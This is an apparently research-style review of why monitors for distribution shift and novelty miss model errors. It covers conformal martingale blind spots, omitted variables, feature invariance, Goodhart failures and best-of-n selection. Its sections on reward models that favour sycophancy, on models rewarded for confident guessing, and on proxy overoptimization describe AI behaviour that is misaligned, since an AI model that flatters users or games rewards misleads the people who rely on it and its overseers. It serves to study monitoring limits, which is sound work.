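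| The model's confidence still matches its accuracy | Reading the accuracy off the average confidence | Changes are mild, and recent checks found a good match |
| New shifts resemble earlier ones | Predicting the loss of accuracy from the size of the input shift | Labelled records exist for many earlier shifts of the same kind |
| Changed answers always disturb the inputs too | Detecting that something changed, without measuring the harm | One cause acts on both, as when a recession cuts incomes and raises defaults |

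According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), purely label-free methods can guarantee a limit on false alarms only with an assumption about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. This assumption is especially fragile because networks calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new kinds of data, as Garg and colleagues note.

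Unlabelled data can sometimes refute one of these assumptions. Label shift, for example, implies that the new inputs are a mixture of the old defaulters' inputs and the old repayers' inputs in a new proportion. If no proportion fits, the assumption is false. But a good fit does not confirm it, because the same inputs could have had different labels.

### How well label-free detectors find changes in the inputs

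Research on data streams calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains that a distribution drifts exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. A detector can therefore look for virtual drift by testing whether the inputs depend on time. Most detectors do this by comparing a window of recent inputs with a window of older ones.

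Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven such detectors on eleven real data streams. They reason that these detectors miss pure concept shift because the detectors read only inputs. They did not test this, although Solozobov cites the benchmark as confirming it. They also point out that most of the artificial streams in two popular software libraries are unsuitable for testing these detectors, because only the labels change.

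The benchmark measures how well the detectors find changes in the inputs, and its evidence from real data is thin. Only one real stream, with five abrupt changes, had both known change points and stable periods in which an alarm would clearly be false. The detector with the best overall score on that stream trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm when the classifier succeeds. At its best settings, it gave a false alarm only about once every 20,700 samples, but it missed three of the five changes. Another detector found all five but gave a false alarm about every 4,900 samples.

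For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to use indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier that starts over after each alarm. This measure favors detectors that raise frequent alarms, and the detector that most often ranked first on it was among the worst on the stream with known changes. The detectors did better on two artificial streams in which the inputs clearly changed 30 times, and most of them caught every change at their best settings.

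### When a monitor has labels but keeps only one number

Labels remove the basic limit because they let a monitor compare predictions with outcomes. A similar limit applies if the monitor reduces each labelled case to a single number.

For example, a model's error rate can stay the same even when the correct answers change. Suppose the lender's model is wrong about people with many store cards and right about an equally large group of freelancers. If the correct answers for both groups reverse, the model becomes right about the first and wrong about the second, so its error rate is unchanged. For reasons like this, Hinder and colleagues warn that the link between a model's errors and real drift is vague and depends heavily on the model.

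Hallberg Szabadváry has studied this limit for conformal test martingales, which check a stream of labelled cases for change. A function A gives each case z = (x, y) a score for how typical it is. The test ranks each new score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases carries no information, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. If nothing has changed, the chance that its capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a large capital is evidence of a change.

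Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves that if the cases are independent and the distribution of A(z) is the same before and after a shift, the p-values stay uniform. No betting strategy can then detect the shift. This is the T(X) argument again, with the labelled case z in place of X and the score A in place of T. (The paper also states the converse, that every other shift does disturb the p-values, but does not prove it.)

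Some of the shifts that such a test misses are harmless. An earlier paper, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), uses two Gaussian variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.5. The score is the probability density of y given x, the ideal choice for making predictions. When the averages of X and Y moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the test's capital grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to (20, 10) instead, the p-values stayed uniform and the test found nothing, even though the old and new data formed two separate clusters. The move to (20, 10) follows the line that relates Y to X, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and the old predictions are still right. Solozobov cites this work as an example of P(Y|X) changing while P(X) stays fixed, but it is P(X) that changes here.

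The later paper's version of the Gaussian example also allows harmful shifts. With a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction of Y is 0.8x, and the score depends only on the size of the residual y − 0.8x, not on its sign or the distribution of X. Suppose that from some date on, every residual keeps its size but becomes positive. P(X) has not changed, but the true answers now exceed the predictions by 0.48 on average at every x. The test cannot detect this even with all the labels, because each score is unchanged. A 95% prediction interval centred on 0.8x would still contain the true answer 95% of the time.

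Most shifts are partly detectable. Let P be the old distribution of labelled cases and T the new one. Hallberg Szabadváry constructs a third distribution, Q*, which is the closest to T among all those that give the same scores as P. To sample from Q*, draw a score from the old distribution, then draw a case with that score from the new one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new then splits exactly into two parts:

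KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖T)

Monitoring the scores can detect only KL(Q*‖T), which equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of scores. KL(P‖Q*) stays hidden because P and Q* produce the same distribution of scores.

In the Gaussian example, suppose both averages move from 0 to 5. The total divergence is about 13.9, of which only about 0.6 is detectable. Most of the hidden 13.3 comes from the move in X, which does no harm by itself, and about 0.8 comes from the signs of the residuals. Evidence accumulates with every case, so even the small detectable part is enough for the test to reject T almost at once. The same test never raises an alarm on data from Q*, in which X has moved just as far and most residuals are positive.

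Hallberg Szabadváry also demonstrates the effect with images. The score was the softmax confidence of a classifier trained on handwritten digits, so this test used no labels. For each digit in a stream, Hallberg Szabadváry found the five handwritten letters whose confidence scores were closest to the digit's and picked one at random. The test quickly detected a stream of ordinary letters but could not distinguish the matched letters from digits.

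The letters in that example were chosen deliberately to hide the shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) discuss the same weakness in detectors that compress their inputs. They guess that such well-hidden shifts are very rare unless an adversary creates them. Using the likelihood ratio t(z)/p(z) as the score A, where t and p are the densities of T and P, removes the hidden part. But this requires knowing the new distribution in advance, and the score may still miss a different shift. Tracking the sign of the residual would catch the one-sided errors in the Gaussian example, but it would miss other shifts, as would any other single number.

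### When the inputs change as well

Pure concept shift may be rare. A recession, for example, changes who applies for loans as well as who repays them, so an input monitor would usually detect a change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) counts such "mixture drift", in which P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, among the kinds that a label-free detector can find. How often real changes take this form is an empirical question, but even if they all did, an alarm would show only that P(X) had changed.

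Solozobov compared two versions of the experiment. One added random noise to three of the applicants' details and left the outcomes alone. The other added the same noise and also reversed up to 20% of the outcomes. Each of the four metrics had the same value in both versions in all ten years, so an operator would have received the same warning whether or not the outcomes had changed.

The warning might not have helped the operator much anyway. With no tampering at all, ordinary turnover of borrowers kept the system's severity rating at "critical" from 2011 to 2018. Solozobov made the test deliberately harsh by never retraining the 2008 model, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports that measures of input shift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Losing a whole group of data columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one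 important column can do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues observe that input distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that nobody can compute the error on new data directly without labels.

An alarm can still be useful evidence if changed inputs and changed answers tend to occur together. Suppose a lender has checked the outcomes after 20 earlier alarms and found that the answers had changed in five cases. This record suggests a 25% chance that they have changed when a new alarm occurs, which may well justify an investigation. But the lender needed the outcomes of earlier loans to estimate that chance. If the inputs moved in the same way every time, the lender cannot tell from the new applications whether the answers have changed this time.

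## How models come to be wrong on inputs they find familiar

Familiar-looking errors have at least four causes. An unrecorded factor may change, a network may discard information that matters, labelers may share a bias, or separately trained models may all be built on the same wrong assumption. More data of the same kind does not correct these errors, and it usually lowers the novelty score.

### A missing variable

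Suppose the lender's form asks about income, credit score and debts, but not about whether an applicant's mortgage has a fixed or a variable rate. Call the mortgage type U. The risk for people with identical forms is an average over the two types:

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U = u) · P(U = u|X)

Suppose that among applicants with the same recorded details (X), 5% of those with fixed-rate mortgages default and 30% of those with variable rates. If a fifth of them have variable rates, the overall default rate is 10%. If that share rises to 60%, the default rate doubles to 20%, although the risk for each type of mortgage hasn't changed. This is concept shift for a lender that records only X, but a lender that also recorded the mortgage type (U) would call it covariate shift, and a novelty score could detect it.

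Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often changes in P(Y|X) do the damage in real tables. They took five datasets from the US census and traffic records, trained models on one place or period and tested them on another. To divide each loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift, they gave most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. The weight of an input x is proportional to

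p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of inputs in the two populations. If the weighted inputs stay the same and only the labels switch from one population to the other, any change in accuracy must come from P(Y|X). The method attributes the rest of the loss to P(X).

In 169 pairs of populations, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Changes in P(Y|X) caused over half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs (the paper's introduction says 80%). These are some of the pairs that Liu and colleagues examined individually:

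| What the model predicts | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
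| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the last row compares two periods, and most of its loss came from changed inputs. Liu and colleagues found no other natural shift in which P(X) played a prominent part. A deployed monitor usually tracks one population over time, so the 87% figure, which comes mostly from comparisons between places, may overstate the problem for such a monitor. The figure also covers only pairs with large losses. On several popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group.

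*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to 7,650 shifts between US states, 2,550 for each of three census questions. It concludes that these shifts consist mainly of changes in P(Y|X), but gives no overall percentage. Its graphs show the 500 pairs with the largest such changes for each question, a selection that would make P(Y|X) look important in almost any dataset. The three questions also appear in the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) is an expanded version of the earlier study. It again finds that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common kind, now across eight datasets and 172 pairs.

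Other researchers are more cautious about separating the two kinds of shift. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from finance, health care, education and other fields, and say that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture. In their tests, a model's original accuracy and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variation in its accuracy after the shift. But either kind of shift can change how common an answer is. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that a change in P(Y|X) is not well defined for inputs that occur in only one population. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with weights that ignore such inputs when measuring changed answers, so their percentages depend partly on the choice of weights.

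Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing variables are to blame. One way to test this is to supply some of the missing information. Zeng and colleagues gave their models a Wikipedia description of each state's economy. This improved predictions of public insurance by 1.4 points on average after some retraining on the new state, but worsened predictions of who had moved. The test is weak because each model was trained on a single state. Everyone in the training data had the same description, so the model could not learn from it how the economy affects people's answers.

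A change in an unrecorded cause may still leave some trace in the inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, the monitor responded to concept shift on one of ten datasets, but only because the sampling used to change the labels also slightly altered the inputs. Real causes can also affect the inputs, for instance if variable-rate mortgages attract younger borrowers.

Images are different, according to Liu and colleagues, because the pixels usually contain everything a person needs to name the object. The same picture gets the same label in California and Puerto Rico unless the labelling is careless. They expect the same of text, and a case study in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) is consistent with this. A classifier of toxic internet comments did worse on comments that mention women than on others. Statistical tests gave strong evidence that a change in the comments had caused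 a substantial loss in some subgroup (a p-value that rounds to 0.00), but no evidence that a change in how similar comments were labelled had done so (0.83). This is only one dataset, and a test can miss a real change. The argument also depends on what the label records. A chest X-ray contains the information needed to label a visible disease, but it lacks some of what determines whether the patient was alive a year later, just as a loan application omits relevant information.

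### Features the network discards

A model can also fail to use information in its input. A network turns an input x into features φ(x), and its output depends only on those features. If two inputs have different correct answers but φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), the network gives both the same answer with the same confidence, so at least one answer is wrong. Any score computed from these features is also the same for both. Li and colleagues' network came close to this with the dogs it placed among the cats.

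In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much an accurate image classifier can ignore. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of numbers and can also turn the list back into the image. The first numbers in the list are the logits, one for each class, and only these determine the classification. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

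The invertible network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, within the 24.7% to 30.4% range of three standard networks, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the effect. Searching for images with matching logits also produced nearly the same effect in a standard network, which shows that it doesn't require an invertible design.

They explain the effect through information theory. Write z_s for the logits and z_n for the other numbers. The information that an image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

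I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; z_s) is the information about the label in the logits, and I(y; z_n | z_s) is the additional information about it in the other numbers. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, rewards the network only for raising the first quantity. Once a few features predict the training labels well, using more features that support the same labels does little to lower the loss.

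In the lender's old records, for example, nearly everyone with many store cards may also have had a low credit score. A network could then rely on the credit score and leave the cards out of its features with almost no loss of accuracy. When people with good credit scores start to collect store cards, the network still rates them as safe. A novelty score computed on the raw application could flag the unusual combination, but one computed on the network's features could not.

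*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves an extreme version of this. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, and the first part alone determines the training label. The most compressed representation that still predicts the label then contains no information about the second part, so any detector that uses this representation cannot detect changes in that part. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to networks trained on a single kind of image. A network trained only on X-rays can diagnose disease without features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures, and the paper reports that detectors built on such networks fail badly at rejecting other pictures. Both proofs assume that training compresses the input as far as possible. Real networks keep more information than that, since feature-based detectors would otherwise fail more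 often than they do.

Training a network to be robust can make it ignore more of the changes that matter. Attackers can often fool a classifier with image changes that people barely notice, so developers train networks to keep the same answer under small changes. But a small change can also alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and overly robust networks still classified it as a 3.

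Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, it was certain to give the original digit's correct label even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made altered digits within this limit and asked people to read them. The network agreed with the people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. People saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so digits whose correct answer had changed could account for nearly all the disagreement. The guarantee held, so the network kept giving those digits their original label, which was now wrong.

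Those percentages are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal use, because Tramèr and colleagues designed the images to cause errors and a change of 0.4 is large. They used handwritten digits because strong guarantees of this kind did not yet exist for more complex images.

A theorem in the same paper applies more widely. It concerns a distance that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled example. A novelty score measures distance from the training data, so unless that distance already encodes the right answers, a low score cannot guarantee that the neighbours' answer is correct for the new input.

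### Biased labels

Labels themselves can be wrong in a consistent direction. This is a particular risk for reward models, which learn from opinions. Developers typically show a rater two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, then fit rewards r with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose the response that agrees with it over the one that corrects it 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward is then higher for agreeing than for correcting by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.20 with 100 such comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000. More data therefore reduces the uncertainty of the estimate but leaves the ranking wrong. New prompts of this kind also look familiar, because people often state opinions in their prompts.

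Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' preferences produce a reward of this sort. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model. With unlimited data, and preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can represent exactly, the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the log-odds of raters preferring agreement are positive on average. The reward can therefore favor correction even when agreement wins the majority vote in most pairs, because a few blatant falsehoods that almost every rater rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28 and the reward favors correction.

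Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because an agreeing response can seem more supportive, or because the raters hold the same false belief as the user. They conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they do not test this.

The researchers measured how common biased rewards are. They took many factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged a reply, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers instructed a language model to agree or to correct, so the responses may differ from those it would give without that instruction. Still, the rates were similar across reward models and question sets.

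Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, rule out the explanation that a reward model favors the user's answer only when it cannot identify the right one. They tested five reward models, each only on questions where it gave the correct answer the highest score when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The model at the top of a leading benchmark did so in 31%.

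The same study found two other biases, involving confidence and length. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When the same wrong answer appeared with and without the admission, all five models preferred the version without it, although the hedged version is less misleading. The oldest model favored wordy answers, as earlier research would predict, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected.

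Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some models. A reward model may therefore overrate a response partly because its style is familiar.

Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues identified directions in the reward models' internal features that correspond to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and deleting them reduced the biases with little loss of accuracy. The same method failed for sycophancy. Users are often right, so agreement with the user is a useful clue to correctness, and the models represent agreement and correctness together. Length can also be a useful clue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses score higher partly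 because they contain more information, though the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

AI judges can have the same bias as human raters, so replacing human raters with AI, a remedy that Shapira and colleagues think their results support, may not remove it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Google's model Gemma compare responses using a constitution, a written set of principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices as a weighted sum of named qualities, and sycophancy received a positive weight. Because the qualities were named, the researchers could see the mistake and refit the model with a rule that sycophancy's weight could not be positive. But they had to know in advance that sycophancy was undesirable, because they could not have learned that from a novelty score.

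### Assumptions that separately trained models share

If one model might be wrong, it seems natural to train several and see whether they agree. How much this reveals depends on why they are wrong. Let f(x) be the true value at x, f̂(x) the prediction of a model that depends on random features of its training, and σ² the variance of the noise in observed outcomes y. The expected squared error is

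E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)) + σ²

or bias squared plus variance plus noise. Ensemble disagreement estimates the variance. It says nothing about the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all the models that the same training procedure could produce.

Suppose the true value is 10 and five models predict 11.7, 11.7, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.3. Their mean is 12, so they share an error of 2, and their SD around that mean is 0.3. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error of a single model is 2² + 0.3² = 4.09, so its typical error is about 2.02. Someone who estimated the error from the models' disagreement would get 0.3, and a margin of two SDs would put the true value between 11.4 and 12.6. Averaging the five predictions reduces the typical error only to about 2.004, and with a hundred such models it would still be about 2.

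Bias can come from the form of the model, as when every member of an ensemble fits a straight line to a curved relationship. It can also come from any of the causes above. Five models trained on the same application forms all lack the variable that the forms omit, and five reward models trained on the same comparisons all learn the raters' shared preference for agreement. The spread of the members' predictions also misses part of the variance if the members differ only in their random starting weights, because it doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of training data.

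In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) report a small test of how much extra models help to detect wrong diagnoses. They trained two types of network on each of two tasks, diagnosing skin lesions from photographs and breast tumours from ultrasound scans. Across the four combinations of network and task, the softmax confidence of a single network detected wrong diagnoses with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.66. Averaging confidence over an ensemble changed none of these by more than 0.002. The study did not test disagreement between the ensemble's members. Its closest measure came from running one network 100 times with random parts switched off, and this score had a higher AUROC than the single network's confidence in only one combination, by 0.004.

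### Language models that repeat the same mistake

Generating several answers from one language model resembles consulting an ensemble. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

−Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers divide into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is about 1.03. If all ten give the same date, it is 0, whether or not the date is right. The score can detect answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but it cannot detect an error that the model repeats.

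Models make such errors even on facts they have learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents hallucinations (fluent but false statements) that had high probability and low semantic entropy, although the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on facts the models knew came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. It used the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and found the same pattern with other thresholds.

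These percentages are shares of the hallucinations, not of all answers, and they exclude questions on which the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Most of the hallucinations fell below the certainty threshold, so certainty is a useful signal. But raising the threshold to catch the rest would also reject correct answers, because the models gave many of those with low certainty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations on the way developers train and grade models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model optimized for such tests learns to guess. Reward models that penalize hedging, as in Fein and colleagues' experiments, also encourage guessing.

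This explains why a model states guesses as facts better than it explains why a model repeats the same wrong guess. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday will tend to give different dates on different attempts, and semantic entropy can detect that. Repeated errors need another cause that pushes every attempt toward the same answer, such as a misconception common in the training text or a misleading phrase in the prompt. Label bias can also cause them. If training has taught a model to agree with the user, ten answers to a mistaken user may all contain the same mistake.

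### Detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors

Besides simulating a perfect novelty detector, Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on 54 combinations of network and novel images, and ranked them separately by how well they found novel images and how well they found wrong predictions. The two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at finding novel images. A developer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could easily pick one that is worse at catching errors.

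The same paper contains some evidence in favor of feature-based scores. The researchers drew a two-dimensional map of a network's features for its own training images. Correctly classified images formed compact clusters, but many misclassified ones lay outside them. Whether an error looks familiar therefore depends on the score as well as the input, because even a training image can have unusual features, and a feature-based score may then catch the error.

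Since such maps can mislead, Guérin and colleagues tested the idea directly by removing the misclassified training images before drawing the boxes for a simple version of Outside-the-Box. The boxes shrank, and the monitor caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, with no real change in the share of its alarms that were correct. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 combinations.

Anthony and Kamnitsas later found a sharper contrast in medical images. They trained their networks on images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on images with these marks. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in a network's features, separated marked from unmarked images with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.77, but separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. Softmax confidence was better at flagging wrong diagnoses, but it was close to guessing at recognizing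 the marks (0.49 to 0.56), because a ruler could make a network more confident.

When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the pictures with the most unusual features, the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than the full set. Discarding pictures on both criteria left more accurate diagnoses and fewer marked pictures, but it rejected many more cases. Of the 16 methods they tried, a confidence-based one had the highest AUROC for flagging wrong diagnoses, 0.71, and they had tuned its settings on the novel pictures.

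## Where optimizing a proxy moves the inputs

An optimizer that searches for high proxy scores tends to find outputs that the proxy overrates. A novelty score can flag these outputs if they are strange, but not if they are ordinary, like the rolled-over loans. Only experiments can show how often each case occurs, but theory can describe the conditions for both.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

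Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator, such as a lender or a training program, that has a goal G but can observe only a metric M. In the simplest version, the regulator accepts every case with M above a threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways that optimizing for M can break the relationship between M and G.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal plus some error, so choosing high values of M also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

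In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A straight line may fit a curve well over the observed range but badly outside it, or the relationship may change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design speed.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes instead of choosing among existing cases. Suppose careful people tend to have savings accounts and to repay their loans. A lender that opens a savings account for every applicant improves the metric without making anyone more careful.

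In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss novelty alarms, so the last column of this table is an inference from their definitions.

| Type | What might happen at the lender | Would an alarm on single applications go off? |
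|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The lender accepts the applicants with the best scores, many of whom the score overrates | Usually not, because they come from the usual pool |
| Extremal | The score rises with loan size, so the lender approves loans far larger than any in its records | Usually yes |
| Causal | The lender opens savings accounts for its applicants | Usually not, because many past applicants had one |
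| Adversarial | Branch managers roll over failing loans | Only if their method leaves unusual records |

There are exceptions. The tallest basketball players are unusual inputs, so a novelty detector might flag them even though the failure is regressional. A storm is an extreme event, but if the gauge reads too low, its readings may stay within their usual range and the detector may miss it.

Novelty detection is best suited to extremal failures. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and says that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a follow-up post, Manheim recommends checking a metric externally before moving into unfamiliar territory. He thinks caution works less well against causal mistakes, because a system with a wrong causal model will use that model to estimate the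 side effects of its plans. A novelty score doesn't help with causal mistakes either, since a savings account looks the same on the form regardless of who opened it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats a reward model's preference for long answers as a possible case of causal Goodhart. If long answers are better only because they tend to be more informative, a language model trained to satisfy that preference may write longer answers that are no better. These answers need not look novel if their lengths stay within the usual range.

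Adversarial cases are the hardest to predict, because the other agent can use any of the first three mechanisms. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, E is the error in the regulator's metric and A is the agent's own goal, both zero on average. Before the regulator chooses, the agent filters the cases, favouring those where A · E is high.

A mortgage broker who wants high commissions could get them by forwarding two groups of applicants to the lender: overrated ones who bring high commissions and underrated ones who bring low commissions. This leaves the average commission among forwarded applicants unchanged. But the lender picks applicants with high scores, who are mostly overrated and therefore mostly bring high commissions. If the commission (A) and the scoring error (E) are independent and normally distributed, and the broker forwards only cases in which both are above average or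 both are below, the commissions on the loans that a very selective lender picks average about 0.8 SDs above the mean. Every application is genuine, and none needs to look unusual.

### Picking the best of the ordinary cases

The regressional case is easy to work out. Let the proxy be

M = G + E

where the value G and the error E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy has a variance of 2, and the expected value of a case with proxy score m is m/2. The top 1% of cases by proxy score average about 3.77 on the proxy and about 1.88 in value. The other 1.88 is error.

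The selected cases have lower true values, on average, than their proxy scores suggest, but they still do better than cases picked at random, which would average 0. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here, that means halving every score, which corrects the expectation but doesn't change which cases rank highest.

Every selected case comes from the same pool as before. If the novelty score is unrelated to the proxy, an alarm that flags 5% of all cases also flags 5% of the selected ones.

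El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies, and that long tails, in which huge errors are not so rare, favour the strong form.

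A cluster of large errors among ordinary inputs has a similar effect. Suppose the proxy adds 10 points to a random 1% of cases, regardless of their value. The top 10% by proxy score then have an average value of about 1.15, because only a tenth of them are overrated. The top 1% have an average value of about 0.01, because nearly all of them are overrated. Stricter selection removes almost all the benefit, even though every selected case comes from the original pool.

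Best-of-n works similarly. A developer draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reference distribution, on which developers fit or check the proxy, is the model's outputs before this selection. Suppose 1% of these outputs fall in a region the proxy overvalues and outscore all the others. The chance that 100 draws all miss the region is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so best-of-100 keeps an overvalued output about 63% of the time. With 10 draws the probability is just under 10%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

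Best-of-n chooses an output that the model could have produced without any optimization, but that output can still have a high novelty score. If an alarm flags 5% of ordinary outputs, more than 99% of sets of 100 contain at least one flagged output, and best-of-100 will select one if the proxy favours strange outputs. Anything with probability ε in the reference distribution has a probability of at most nε under best-of-n. An output that occurs once in a million draws will be chosen in at most one in 10,000 rounds of best-of-100, but outputs at the strange end of the ordinary range can be chosen often.

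Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Training can turn a once-in-a-million output into the model's usual answer if the proxy rewards it enough. Stronger optimization therefore makes strange outputs easier to reach, but whether training produces them depends on where the proxy's largest errors are. A reward model that learned the raters' preference for agreement misjudges ordinary answers, so an optimizer can exploit the error without producing unusual outputs.

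### Unusual inputs and unusual mixtures

Optimization can also produce an unusual mixture of familiar inputs. Two standard measures show how far a new distribution π departs from the reference distribution μ. Both use the ratio π(x)/μ(x), which shows how much more common an output x has become, and both average over outputs from π:

KL(π‖μ) = average of log(π(x)/μ(x))

χ²(π‖μ) = average of (π(x)/μ(x) − 1)

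The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the second is the chi-squared divergence. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model produces outputs only from the overvalued region that held 1% of the reference distribution, in their original proportions. Each output is familiar but now 100 times as common, so both divergences are large, with a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

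For best-of-100 with no tied scores, the KL divergence is log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6, and the chi-squared divergence is about 49. These values depend only on the number of draws, not on what the proxy rewards.

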